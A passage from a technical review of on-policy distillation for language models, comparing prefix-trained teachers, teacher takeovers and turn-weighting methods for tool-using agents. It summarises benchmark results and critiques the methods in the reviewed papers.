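| Train on late tokens alone | Accuracy stalls or falls | Little change unless the few informative tokens get more weight | Accuracy rises about as much as with early tokens |
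| Add late tokens without reducing the weight of early ones | Accuracy falls | No change | No change |

The replacement test matters most because it measures reliability without training, so neither the optimizer nor the overlap between gradients can affect the result. It is also practical to run. Testing 200 late positions, with 64 continuations each for the original token and its replacement, takes 25,600 continuations, compared with about 18,000 rollouts in each of Yao's mathematics runs.

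## Teachers trained to continue from a student's unfinished answer

Cutting rollouts short discards the teacher's unreliable scores late in an answer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* does this selectively, training on the whole answer when the student got it right and only on the opening when the student got it wrong. Two teams instead retrained the teacher to try to improve its late scores. Developers normally train teachers only to solve problems from the start, which is a different task from continuing another model's flawed attempt.

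### Three teachers on the same prefixes

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. They prepared the teacher in four steps:

1. The untrained student writes one answer to each problem.
2. A program cuts the answer at up to two random points between 15% and 85% of its length, and discards any prefix that already contains a final answer.
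3. The teacher writes eight continuations of each unfinished answer. It cannot change the student's text and does not see the reference answer.
4. A continuation earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning compares the eight with one another and updates the teacher on its own tokens only.

The team trained another copy of the teacher for the same number of updates, but had it start from the problem statement alone. The team then gave all three teachers the same unfinished student answers from eight mathematics tests. The table shows the percentage of problems each teacher solved.

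| Teacher | Alone | After 20% of the student's answer | After 40% | After 60% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 56.6 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 50.4 |
| Problem-trained | 61.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| Prefix-trained | 60.2 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the teacher by 3.8 points when it worked alone, but by only 0.5 points on average when it continued a student's unfinished answer. When the student's answer was cut off at the two latest points, the trained teacher did slightly worse than the original teacher. Training the teacher on students' unfinished answers improved its continuations by 3.0 points.

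Ma and colleagues trained each teacher only once, and some results on individual tests look odd. The problem-trained teacher solved 85.6% of MATH500 when it started from scratch, but 89.9% when it continued from the first fifth of a much weaker student's answer. Differences of about a point therefore mean little. The prefix-trained teacher's lead of about 4 points on the two longest prefixes is more convincing.

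### A steeper decline

*Meet Students Where They Are* trains teachers in almost the same way and adds a baseline, the student's accuracy when it continues its own unfinished answer. The completed answer is just another sample from the student, so average accuracy is the same wherever the answer is cut off. A teacher whose accuracy falls to this baseline is no better than the student at finishing the answer.

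| Teacher | Alone | After 50% | After 90% | Student's own level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 61.0 | 28.9 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, prefix-trained | 54.4 | 49.9 | 47.7 | 12.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B, original | 46.6 | 37.1 | 36.5 | 29.6 |
| R1-Distill-7B, prefix-trained | 49.1 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 29.6 |

The original Qwen3-4B, used as the teacher, outscored its student, Qwen3-4B-Base, by 48.5 points when it answered on its own. When it continued from the first 90% of a student's answer, its lead was only 9.9 points. Prefix training, which trains the teacher to continue from unfinished student answers, raised that lead to 35.2 points.

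Besides the flawed reasoning in the prefix, its short length may contribute to this steep fall. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a long reasoning phase, and the base model's short solutions may switch that phase off. When continuing from 90% of a student answer, Qwen3-4B solved 25.0% of AIME 2024 and 16.9% of AIME 2025. Cui and colleagues measured a similar score, 19.6%, on AIME problems when the same model wrote only about 3,000 tokens per answer. Prefix training may therefore have taught Qwen3-4B to resume long reasoning as well as to correct mistakes. The paper did not test prefixes of similar length from other models, which would have helped to separate these effects.

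### Why rewarding the final answer could improve token scores

The teacher's training maximizes

J(φ) = E[R(x, y₁…yₖ, c)]

Here x is the problem, y₁…yₖ is the student's prefix, c is the continuation written by a teacher with parameters φ, and R is 1 if the final answer is correct. On-policy distillation later uses the teacher's next-token probabilities after such prefixes. Training the teacher on student prefixes changes those probabilities directly, while training it from the problem statement alone changes them only through generalization.

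In the earlier invented example, the teacher would continue with the student's mistake 70% of the time and write "Wait" 30% of the time. Suppose that continuing leads to a correct answer in 10% of cases and "Wait" in 60%. The average reward is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, so relative to that average, "Wait" scores +0.35 and continuing scores −0.15. Training might then raise the teacher's probability for "Wait" to 0.6. For a student that writes "Wait" 5% of the time, the log-ratio reward for "Wait" would rise from +1.79 to +2.48, and the penalty for continuing would grow from −0.31 to −0.87.

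According to the paper, this argument motivates the method but doesn't prove it, because the reward doesn't measure individual token probabilities. A teacher could learn to write "Wait" and start again after every prefix, whether the prefix is sound or flawed. Its continuation accuracy would rise, but its scores would no longer distinguish good steps from mistakes. The students that learn from these teachers provide better evidence.

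### What the students gained

The table gives average student accuracy after ordinary OPD. The first three rows are from *Meet Students Where They Are*, which used five tests, and the last row is from Ma and colleagues, who used eight.

| Student / teacher | Before OPD | Original teacher | Problem-trained | Prefix-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base / Qwen3-4B | 12.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 35.3 |
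| R1-Distill-1.5B / R1-Distill-7B | 29.6 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B / JustRL-1.5B | 29.6 | 42.0 | not tested | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B / Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 22.5 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |

The prefix-trained teacher produced the best student in every row, though the gain with JustRL-1.5B is too small to be reliable without repeat runs. In Li's experiments, the same student learned nothing from R1-Distill-7B. Here, ordinary reinforcement learning on that teacher accounted for 2.2 of the 3.0 points gained. This fits Li's condition that a teacher needs abilities the student lacks, and it leaves less of the gain to be explained by the teacher's unfamiliarity with the student's prefixes.

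In Ma's experiments, discarding late scores helped the student more than improving them. With the problem-trained teacher, limiting rollouts to 4,096 tokens raised the student's average from 39.4 to 44.5. Switching to the prefix-trained teacher and keeping full rollouts raised it to 41.3. Doing both raised it to 46.6, so the prefix-trained teacher still helped when rollouts were shorter.

Preparing a teacher also requires an answer key, so OPD loses the advantage of not needing one. It can take a lot of compute too. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, the teacher generated eight continuations per problem in each of five passes through the data, while the student generated four rollouts per problem in a single pass, a tenfold difference. Ma and colleagues used a smaller run of about 33,000 continuations but did not include it in their compute comparison.

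A developer can train the teacher once and reuse it for several students. Ma and colleagues successfully reused theirs with Qwen3-0.6B, although it had trained only on prefixes from the larger student. However, a student's writing changes as it learns, so the prefixes go out of date. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, a second round with fresh prefixes raised the Qwen3-4B-Base student's score from 35.3 to 36.6. That round also trained the teacher and student for longer, which could account for the gain.

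### Replacing one token

The most direct way to test a teacher's advice is to put its token into the student's answer and let the student finish. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* (not the earlier paper with the same main title) did this with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The researchers chose ten problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts and the student in none. In the student's 40 failed answers, they found 5,926 positions where the two models preferred different tokens.

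At each position, the teacher wrote a passage of a given length and the student completed the answer. For comparison, the student also continued 16 times from the same prefix without help. One teacher token raised the success rate from 9.91% to 11.31%.

| Teacher writes | Gain in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.41 |
| 16 tokens | 3.25 |
| 128 tokens | 16.51 |
| The rest of the answer | 79.68 |

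The last gain is so large partly because of how the researchers chose the problems. For the other rows, a rough calculation suggests that longer passages help because they contain more positions where the models disagree, rather than because they pass on a skill that single tokens cannot. The models disagree at about 14% of positions in text the teacher writes, so a 16-token passage contains about 3 disagreements and a 128-token passage about 19. That makes the gain per disagreement about 1.1 points for the shorter passage and 0.9 for the longer one, no more than for a single token.

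A second experiment supports this reading. On 200 randomly chosen problems, the student wrote each answer, but the program replaced some of its tokens with the teacher's top-ranked token at positions where the two disagreed. With about 408 replacements per answer, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's own 76.9%. With about 23 replacements, accuracy was 36.1% when the positions were chosen at random from the disagreements and 54.3% when a similar number were made where the KL divergence was largest.

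The teacher can therefore pass its skill to the student one token at a time, as long as it responds to each new prefix. In training, the student must learn to make these choices itself. After ordinary OPD with the same two models, the student's accuracy had risen from 27.1% to 48.8%, but it had adopted the teacher's preference at only 35.5% of the original disagreements. Token replacement gained 5.3 points where the teacher's top choice was outside the student's top 16 tokens, clearly more than at the other disagreements. Training resolved only 14.6% of the disagreements outside the top 16, probably because the loss covered only those 16 tokens.

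The scores were poor at identifying which single replacement would help. KL divergence at a position had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, for predicting whether the teacher's token would beat the student's unaided attempts. Combining thirteen measures raised this to 0.55. Part of the difficulty is noise, since each success rate is estimated from at most 16 continuations, most of which fail. Choosing many positions by KL worked much better, which suggests that the scores carry information that is hard to detect one position at a time.

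The experiment also provides evidence on whether scores late in an answer are unreliable. One teacher token added 2.6 points in the last fifth of an answer and 0.7 in the first, though neither figure differed reliably from the rest. A teacher that took over in the last fifth succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 94% for one that took over in the first fifth. For this pair of models, late advice remained useful even in failed answers. But the student's answers were at most 3,072 tokens long, far short of the lengths at which Li's runs collapsed.

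### Letting the teacher write part of the rollout

Ma's full method uses the takeover rule from an earlier method, Relay-OPD. The teacher takes over the writing when its most likely next token is a word such as "Wait" or "But" and none of the student's five most likely tokens is such a word. The teacher writes up to 256 tokens or three paragraphs before the student resumes, and it can take over at most twice per answer. It then scores the whole text, including its own passages.

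This helps with good tokens that the student almost never samples. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the token receives a log-ratio reward of +6.2 as soon as the teacher writes it.

| Teacher | Student writes everything | With takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Problem-trained | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| Prefix-trained | 41.3 | 47.7 |

Takeovers added 5.4 to 6.4 points with every teacher, roughly three times the gain from prefix training over problem training. The 8.3-point improvement in the paper's abstract combines both gains. With takeovers, the prefix-trained teacher kept an advantage of 2.1 to 2.3 points across three runs of student training.

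### A teacher split between correcting and continuing

*PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what scoring alone leaves out. The student was solving Survo, a puzzle where you fill a grid so that its rows and columns add up correctly, and it made an early error and carried on. At later positions, the teacher repeatedly split its probability between "Wait", which would begin a correction, and "Let" or "So", which would continue the faulty argument.

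Such scores give the student conflicting training signals. Even where the teacher prefers "Wait", the student's uncorrected reasoning follows, so the student gets no training on what should come after "Wait". If the teacher writes the correction, the rollout includes the whole recovery, and the teacher's preferences throughout it are mostly clear.

PIVOT uses eight rollouts per problem, six of which the student writes alone. In the other two, the student writes 512 tokens, the teacher continues for up to 4,096 tokens (8,192 in mathematics), and the student finishes. All eight rollouts receive an outcome reward, and a KL loss trains the student towards the teacher on only the teacher-written tokens. The table shows accuracy on three kinds of logic puzzle that the student could almost never solve before training.

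| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Outcome reward, teacher writes openings but gives no scores | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outcome reward, teacher scores the student's rollouts | 41.7 | 13.9 | 2.9 |
| PIVOT | 72.9 | 25.4 | 8.4 |

Teacher-written text did not help without token-level training on it, because the student then learned to continue from good openings but not to produce them. PIVOT's lead over scoring alone may not come entirely from the teacher's writing, since the two methods also compare different lists of tokens, and PIVOT gradually reduces the weight of the teacher's loss while the other method keeps it constant. The benefit was much smaller in mathematics, where PIVOT solved 23.1% of a set of hard problems, compared with 20.7% for training on outcome rewards alone.

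Accuracy on all three puzzles was lower when the teacher wrote from the start instead of continuing from the student's short opening. On Minesweeper, it also fell when the teacher wrote the first 512 tokens in the student's place. In one Survo puzzle with ten empty cells, a teacher working from the start filled only two within its 4,096 tokens and gave the others new names. The student then failed to finish in all four attempts. When the teacher built on the student's set-up, it filled all ten cells and the student finished every time. When the teacher took over only after 2,048 tokens, the student solved the remaining cells but ran out of space to give the answer.

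Yang and colleagues also found that a few long passages worked better than many short ones. Two passages of up to 4,096 tokens per problem gave 50.7% on Survo in a version with a different KL loss, while eight passages of up to 1,024 tokens gave 33.5%. With eight assisted rollouts, the student would write none of the usual eight alone, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the token-replacement results.

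### How much the teacher should write

A student in use has no teacher to take over, so training on too much teacher-written text brings back the mismatch that on-policy training was meant to remove. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, measure the departure from the student's own behaviour as

L = (1/N) × Σ [log π_T(aₜ) − log π_S(aₜ)]

where N is the length of the answer and the sum covers only the tokens aₜ that the teacher π_T wrote. If the teacher writes 100 of 1,000 tokens and its log-probability for them is 1 higher on average than that of the student π_S, then L = 0.1.

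Rollout accuracy and L both rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount the teacher wrote, so the first few teacher tokens added the most accuracy and the most departure per token. The team then trained Qwen3-0.6B with a limit of 515 tokens per rollout. Peak accuracy was 67.0% without teacher writing, 68.5% when the teacher wrote 15.6% of the text, and 64.5% when it wrote 31.5%. At 31.5%, the model kept 2.25 times as large a share of its peak accuracy to the end of training as it did with ordinary OPD. Ordinary OPD must therefore have lost more than half of its peak accuracy in this very restricted setting.

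The team's method, MAESTRO, measures how much the teacher and student disagree over each paragraph. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over, and it writes more paragraphs if the disagreement is larger. The rollout ends after the second takeover. On the same eight tests that Ma and colleagues used, a Qwen3-1.7B student reached 47.1%, compared with 45.2% for Relay-OPD and 41.2% for ordinary OPD. The teacher's share of the text fell from about 16% to 5% during training as the two models disagreed less.

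The advantage over Relay-OPD seems to depend on careful tuning. Wang and colleagues tried six other values for the two settings that control how much the start of a paragraph counts, and all six gave scores between 43.4% and 44.6%, below Relay-OPD's.

A teacher takes longer to write text than to score it, and Wang and colleagues gave the teacher four of their eight GPUs. Shorter rollouts can offset the extra time, and MAESTRO's were 67% shorter than ordinary OPD's. In Ma's experiments, training the best student with takeovers used 16.4 GPU hours, compared with 36.9 for a student trained with the 4,096-token cut and the problem-trained teacher. Neither figure includes training the teacher.

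## Tool-using agents: errors that spread across turns

An agent's history alternates between text the model wrote and text its tools returned, such as web pages, error messages or descriptions of a room. Training doesn't score the tool output, because neither the student nor the teacher wrote it, but every later token depends on it. A model solving a mathematics problem writes its whole history itself, unless a teacher takes over, and it can still disregard a wrong sentence in a proof. An agent's wrong action, however, changes what the agent sees next, and sometimes what it can still do. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong name gets pages about the wrong person, and one that deletes a file can't read it afterwards.

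*ToolOPD* (2026) describes long tasks whose outcome depends on a few tool decisions, such as which interface to call or which settings to use. These decisions are also harder to find because they occur among many routine queries.

Much of the research uses text-based simulated environments. ALFWorld has six kinds of household task, such as heating an object and then putting it somewhere. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that matches an instruction. ScienceWorld is a virtual laboratory with 30 types of task from the elementary-school science curriculum.

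### A plate that never gets washed

In an invented task like those in ALFWorld, the agent must put a clean plate in the cabinet. It picks up a dirty plate from the countertop, but at turn 3 it writes that the plate is clean and goes to the cabinet instead of the sink. To keep the example short, the table treats each action as a single token.

| Turn | Student's action | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio reward |
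|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the countertop | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| 2 | Take the plate | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Go to the cabinet | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| 4 | Open the cabinet | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| 5 | Put the plate in the cabinet | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| 6 | Close the cabinet | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.05 |

The penalty at turn 3 is useful. From turn 4 onward, the history includes the student's claim that the plate is clean, and opening the cabinet is a sensible next step for an agent standing in front of it with a clean plate. The teacher's predictions are therefore similar to the student's, and the scores are close to zero. The task never registers as complete, so the student opens and closes the cabinet until it reaches the 30-turn limit. The last 27 scores provide almost no information about how to get the plate washed.

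### Failed tool calls

The gap between the two models shrinks in this example, but it can also grow. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied small students that solve mathematics, science and programming problems with a Python interpreter. They measured the gap at each step as the average absolute log-ratio over the step's tokens. In a sample of 800 rollouts, the gap widened gradually when the student only wrote text and much faster after failed tool calls. The teacher's entropy also rose late in the rollouts that went wrong.

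The paper also offers a proof that a failed tool call must sharply widen the gap between the two models' predictions, but the proof is flawed. It sets an upper limit on how far a tool's message can shift each model's predictions, while the conclusion needs a lower limit. A message could also shift both models' predictions in the same direction, which need not widen the gap.

Their method, SOD (step-wise on-policy distillation), multiplies all of a step's scores by a weight:

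wₖ = min(d₁/d₂ × d₂/d₃ × … × dₖ₋₁/dₖ, 1.2)

Here dₖ is the gap at step k, and the first step has a weight of 1. Everything in the product cancels except the first and last gaps, so the weight is d₁/dₖ, capped at 1.2. The table follows a real rollout on a problem about the roots of a polynomial, in which the interpreter could not load a numerical library. The last column, added here, is the weight multiplied by the gap.

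| Step | What the student did | Gap | Teacher's entropy | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called the library, which failed | 0.218 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Tried nearly the same code | 0.305 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Tried it again | 0.476 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Gave up and guessed 15 | 0.713 | 1.87 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 5 | Made another call, then answered 15 (correct answer: 1,536) | 1.284 | 2.38 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

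The last column is constant because multiplying d₁/dₖ by dₖ always gives d₁. SOD therefore keeps using the teacher after an error, but scales its scores down to their average size at the first step. If the student recovers, the weight rises again. In another rollout, the weight fell to 0.41 during a run of failed calls and returned to 1.20 after the student rewrote its code.

A large gap can also mean that the teacher is right. At step 4 above, the student deserved a penalty for rambling and making up an answer. In the plate example, SOD would give the mistake at turn 3 a weight of about 0.04 and the pointless turns after it a weight of 1.2. Real turns contain many tokens, so their averages vary less than in this example, but the rule still reduces the weight both when the teacher is unreliable and when the student has just made a serious mistake.

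Zhong and colleagues combined the teacher's scores with an outcome reward. Averaged over four tests and five training runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 24.2 with SOD and 20.0 with ordinary OPD. This is the relative improvement of 20.86% given in the paper's abstract. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 43.0 with SOD and 36.3 with OPD. Training took about as long as with OPD, because SOD reuses probabilities that OPD has already computed. The table gives the larger student's results under other rules.

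| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 25.4 |
| No teacher scores after the first failed call | 31.9 |
| Equal weights | 34.7 |
| Weights that shrink by 10% a step after the first failed call | 37.1 |
| SOD without the cap of 1.2 | 38.1 |
| SOD without the outcome reward | 40.8 |
| SOD | 43.0 |

Discarding every score after the first failed call worked worse than keeping them all at full weight, so the teacher's scores were still useful on balance after errors, though less certain. SOD's advantage may come largely from keeping a few steps with very large scores from dominating the update.

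The equal-weights run matches the description of the ordinary OPD run that scored 36.3, yet their scores differ by 1.6 points. Differences of that size in the table therefore mean little, but SOD's lead is several times larger.

### Lengthening the attempt gradually

*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when students with fewer than 3 billion parameters trained with ordinary OPD in ALFWorld, their KL divergence from the teacher climbed and their success rate fell to nearly zero. Larger students did learn, but their divergence over a whole attempt started at around 1,000 before settling near 60. Within an attempt, divergence rose from turn to turn. The team acknowledges that this rise could occur because the student cannot imitate the teacher or because the teacher is uncertain in unfamiliar situations.

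Their remedy, temporal curriculum on-policy distillation (TCOD), controls how many turns the student takes. In the forward-to-backward version, the student always starts at the beginning of the task, and the limit at training step n is

k = k_start + ⌊n/η⌋

This resembles the growing horizon that POPD uses for single answers, but it counts turns instead of tokens. The main experiments used k_start = 1 and η = 2, so the limit grew by one turn every two training steps and reached ALFWorld's 30 turns at step 58 of 250. The student first practises the opening turns, where few errors can have accumulated. By the time it trains on later turns, it should make fewer early mistakes and so reach situations the teacher handles better.

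In the backward-to-forward version, the program at first replays most of a successful teacher attempt, and the student takes only the last few turns. The replayed part then shrinks until the student does the whole task. Unlike the forward version, this one needs a stock of successful attempts.

The table gives ALFWorld success rates with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had learned the tasks through reinforcement learning. The teacher itself succeeded in 85.7% of tasks in familiar rooms and 76.9% in new ones.

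| Training | 3B student, familiar rooms | 3B student, new rooms | 7B student, familiar rooms | 7B student, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful teacher attempts | 32.1 | 25.4 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary OPD | 65.7 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| TCOD, forward to backward | 81.4 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TCOD, backward to forward | 77.9 | 70.9 | 86.4 | 77.6 |

In a second set of experiments, a general-purpose 30-billion-parameter teacher trained students on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The forward curriculum helped most where ordinary OPD had failed. A 1.7-billion-parameter student had an average success rate of 0.2% with ordinary OPD and 18.6% with the curriculum. A 4-billion-parameter student, which had not collapsed under ordinary OPD, improved only from 27.6% to 29.5%. The curriculum also cut total training time by nearly 32%, because the early attempts were short.

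Wang and colleagues also argue that students can learn to do what their teacher cannot. On 121 tasks that the teacher had failed in all ten attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student later succeeded 20.7% of the time and the teacher 6.6%. But selecting tasks that the teacher had failed favours the student, and a student trained with ordinary OPD also beat the teacher, at 13.2%.

### Late turns that barely count

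*TurnOPD* reports the opposite pattern in ALFWorld, with KL divergence per token highest in the first turns and lower and noisier in later ones. The conflict with Wang's results may come partly from the units. Wang and colleagues report values near 1,000, which suggests that they summed the divergence over many tokens, and their small students' responses grew longer from turn to turn.

The researchers then compared successful and failed attempts. If the divergence measured how much correction the student needs, it should be higher in the failures. In ALFWorld, it was mostly lower, especially in late turns. In a task that required several web-style searches of Wikipedia, it was higher in the failures, but mainly in the early turns.

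Their explanation is that failing agents fall into loops, which lower the divergence just as repetition does in single answers. Suppose the context forces a share λ of both models' probability onto the same tokens, and the models are free to differ only in the rest. Then

KL(student ‖ teacher) ≤ (1 − λ) × KL(student's free part ‖ teacher's free part)

For example, a looping agent might have λ = 0.95 and a divergence of 1.0 in the free part, so its measured divergence is at most 0.05. A successful agent with λ = 0.5 and a free divergence of 0.5 could have a measured divergence as high as 0.25. The failing agent would appear to need less correction, even though the two models differ more on what to do. The same thing happens in the plate example once the student reaches the cabinet.

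Late turns also have little influence on training. In ALFWorld, with a 4-billion-parameter student, the first turn accounted for about a quarter of the loss and the first three for nearly half. The last third of the turns that the researchers could measure reliably accounted for only 3.6–4.5%. Some imbalance is expected because only about a fifth of attempts lasted that long, but the divergence in those turns was also less than half as large as in the earliest third.

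TurnOPD has one rule for how long attempts run and another for how much each turn counts. To set the length, it calculates two depths:

1. The first is the average turn number, with each turn weighted by its divergence and by the share of attempts that reach it.
2. The second is the turn by which 80% of successful attempts have finished. TurnOPD estimates this from full-length attempts, which it runs at every eighth training step.

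It uses the larger of the two and smooths the result over time. In ALFWorld, the second depth soon determined the limit, so the method mostly amounted to stopping runs once most successful ones would have finished.

The other rule gives turn t the weight

(1 − α) × nₜ/N + α/T

where nₜ is the number of tokens in the turn, N is the number in the whole attempt, T is the number of turns, and α rises from 0 to 1 during training. If four turns have 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens, the last turn's weight starts at 10%, reaches 17.5% halfway through training and ends at 25%.

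The table shows accuracy after 100 training steps, with the training time in brackets. Each student had a larger teacher trained on the same task with reinforcement learning.

| Task and student | Ordinary OPD | TCOD, forward to backward | TurnOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 83.0 (4.4 h) | 80.1 (1.9 h) | 86.3 (1.9 h) |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 91.8 (2.9 h) | 86.5 (1.9 h) | 92.2 (2.2 h) |
| Wikipedia search, 2B | 47.8 (4.5 h) | 47.8 (3.8 h) | 47.2 (2.9 h) |
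| WebShop, 1.7B | 81.7 (1.6 h) | 81.7 (1.3 h) | 82.8 (1.2 h) |

The time savings are clear, but most of the accuracy gains are small, and the paper reports variation between checkpoints, not between repeated runs. TCOD also saved time but scored below ordinary OPD in ALFWorld. Its students trained for only 100 steps, so they had less practice on full-length attempts than in Wang's 250-step runs.

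The 1.7-billion-parameter student also learned well from ordinary OPD in TurnOPD's experiments, although a student of the same size had collapsed in Wang's. TurnOPD's specialized teacher solved 91% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40% for Wang's general-purpose teacher. Using a specialized teacher does not fully explain the different outcomes, because Wang and colleagues also saw a 1.5-billion-parameter student collapse with a specialized teacher. TurnOPD's software also rejected invalid actions before they reached the environment, which may have kept early errors from accumulating.

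Separate runs with the smaller ALFWorld student tested each rule alone. Shortening the attempts cut the time from 4.4 to 2.0 hours and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.8. Changing the weights while keeping full-length attempts raised accuracy to 85.1. Giving all turns equal weight from the start worked just as well, at 85.0, so changing the weights gradually mattered little. In that run, the deepest third of turns supplied about 30% of the loss, up from 3% or less. Accuracy should have fallen if the teacher's signal on those turns had been mostly wrong, but it rose.

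SOD reduces the weight of late steps and TurnOPD increases it, yet both improved their students. These results are compatible because both methods spread the loss more evenly across an attempt. In SOD's experiments, failed tool calls produced very large late scores that could outweigh the early ones. In ALFWorld, the early turns dominated.

### Training from stored histories

Running the environment takes up much of the time in agent training, because an attempt may have to wait for web searches or software tests. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* proposes ReOPD, which avoids these waits by storing the teacher's attempts in advance. The student writes a single turn from some point in a stored history, and the teacher scores it without running the action. ReOPD favours early turns, where the teacher's history is still likely to resemble one the student would produce. In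 short tasks with a Python interpreter or a search engine, it matched or improved on the accuracy of ordinary on-policy distillation, and each rollout was at least four times as fast.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, tested replay on much longer tasks and found that it needed changes. Their version, CARE-OPD, makes three:

- The untrained student begins about 10% of the stored attempts, and the teacher finishes them. The histories then include some of the student's mistakes.
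- After each successful attempt, the teacher reviews the whole record and picks the 40% of its own turns that later evidence shows to have mattered, such as a correct diagnosis of a bug. Training uses only these turns.
- In each batch, the program discards the student responses on which the teacher is least confident.

The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, for a 9-billion-parameter student. The student solved 53.2% of the bugs before training, and its 27-billion-parameter teacher solved 67.2%. In the asynchronous runs, the student keeps generating attempts while training continues, so a slow attempt delays the others less.

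| Training | Bugs solved | Hours | Actions in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPD, one random turn per attempt | 57.7% | 7.5 | 310,000 |
| The same, asynchronous | 57.1% | 5.5 | 308,000 |
| Asynchronous OPD, every turn | 56.5% | 5.8 | 315,000 |
| Replay of teacher attempts, random turns | 53.7% | 2.9 | 170,000 |
| CARE-OPD | 59.5% | 3.0 | 171,000 |

These attempts averaged 85 turns, so training on one random turn from each used about 1% of the available supervision. It did no worse than training on every turn. Results were similar on a set of difficult research questions, where training on one turn per attempt reached 47.1% and training on every turn reached 47.2%. Turns in the same attempt share most of their history, so their scores may largely repeat one another, as Yao and colleagues found within single answers. Unreliable scores for late turns could also have offset the benefit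 of the extra supervision.

Simple replay barely improved on the untrained student, and favoring early turns, as ReOPD does, added only 0.2 points. Using the teacher to select turns added 3.6 points, while using a random 40% of turns added nothing. The student-written beginnings and the confidence filter together added 3.4 points. The time saving looks reliable because the 3.0 hours include collecting the attempts and selecting the turns, though they exclude training the teacher.

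The method never executes the student's replayed actions, so a command with a plausible but wrong file name could score well. The filter doesn't solve this, because it measures the teacher's confidence rather than whether the response works. The teacher also judges in hindsight which turns were important. Testing that judgement would require continuing the same attempt with and without the chosen action.

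### What each method changes

| Method | Scores fewer turns | Changes the weights | Changes the situations the student sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOD | No | Yes, according to the gap | No |
| TCOD, forward to backward | Early in training | No | Only by leaving out late turns |
| TCOD, backward to forward | Early in training | No | Yes, by starting from successful teacher attempts |
| TurnOPD | Yes | Yes, towards equal turns | Only by leaving out late turns |
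| CARE-OPD | Yes | Only by discarding responses | Yes, by using stored histories |

In the plate example, reweighting can't give a student that has gone to the cabinet practice at washing the plate, because the student never goes to the sink. It needs a different history, which *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) provides by running a tool call only after the teacher has approved it. Compared with an ordinary distillation method followed by the same amount of reinforcement learning, this raised the best result in four attempts by 2.5 points on search-based tasks and 2.8 on image-based ones. In *UOPD* (2026), the teacher takes over when it is uncertain about the student's action, and the student trains on the correction. Both methods risk the same mismatch as other teacher-written rollouts.

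Most of these tasks are much shorter than the work agents did by late 2026, when they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In Wang's experiments, an ALFWorld or ScienceWorld attempt ended after 30 turns of at most 512 tokens each, or about 15,000 tokens, and a WebShop attempt ended after 15 turns. SOD's students could make up to 16 tool calls. Hou's software repairs, at 85 turns, come closest to real work. At that length, choosing turns by position alone was almost no better than choosing them at random.

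## Testing whether a correction improves an agent's later turns

Hou and colleagues relied on a teacher's hindsight to pick the turns worth training on. A more direct method is to return the agent to an earlier state, give it a correction, and see whether its next few turns improve. *Dense Is Not Enough*, published in September 2026, bases a training method, LENS-OPD, on such a test. It distinguishes whether a correction helps the student's later behaviour from whether the student can learn it at its present stage.

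### Useful corrections and learnable ones

A choice that suits the teacher can hurt the student. In an invented example, a student is equally likely to use algebra or list cases. It succeeds 20% of the time with algebra and 60% with cases, or 40% overall. The teacher is good at algebra and picks it 80% of the time. If the student copied that preference without getting better at either method, its success rate would fall to 28%. More generally, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* that a small step towards the teacher's choice lowers the expected reward whenever the log-ratio reward has a negative covariance with the student's own chance of success after each choice.

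A correction can also be useful but hard to learn. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a solver that computes the shortest way to finish any ALFWorld task. The study examined 72 failed attempts in which Qwen3-8B had taken an action that lengthened this route or made the task impossible. Correcting the first such action raised success on replay from 8% to 59%. The model was then trained with OPD, with a copy of itself that had privileged information as the teacher. The median probability of the original mistakes fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. But the right action still had a probability below 1% at every one of these turns, so the student would sample it too rarely for training on its own samples to reinforce it.

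### What the diagnostics found

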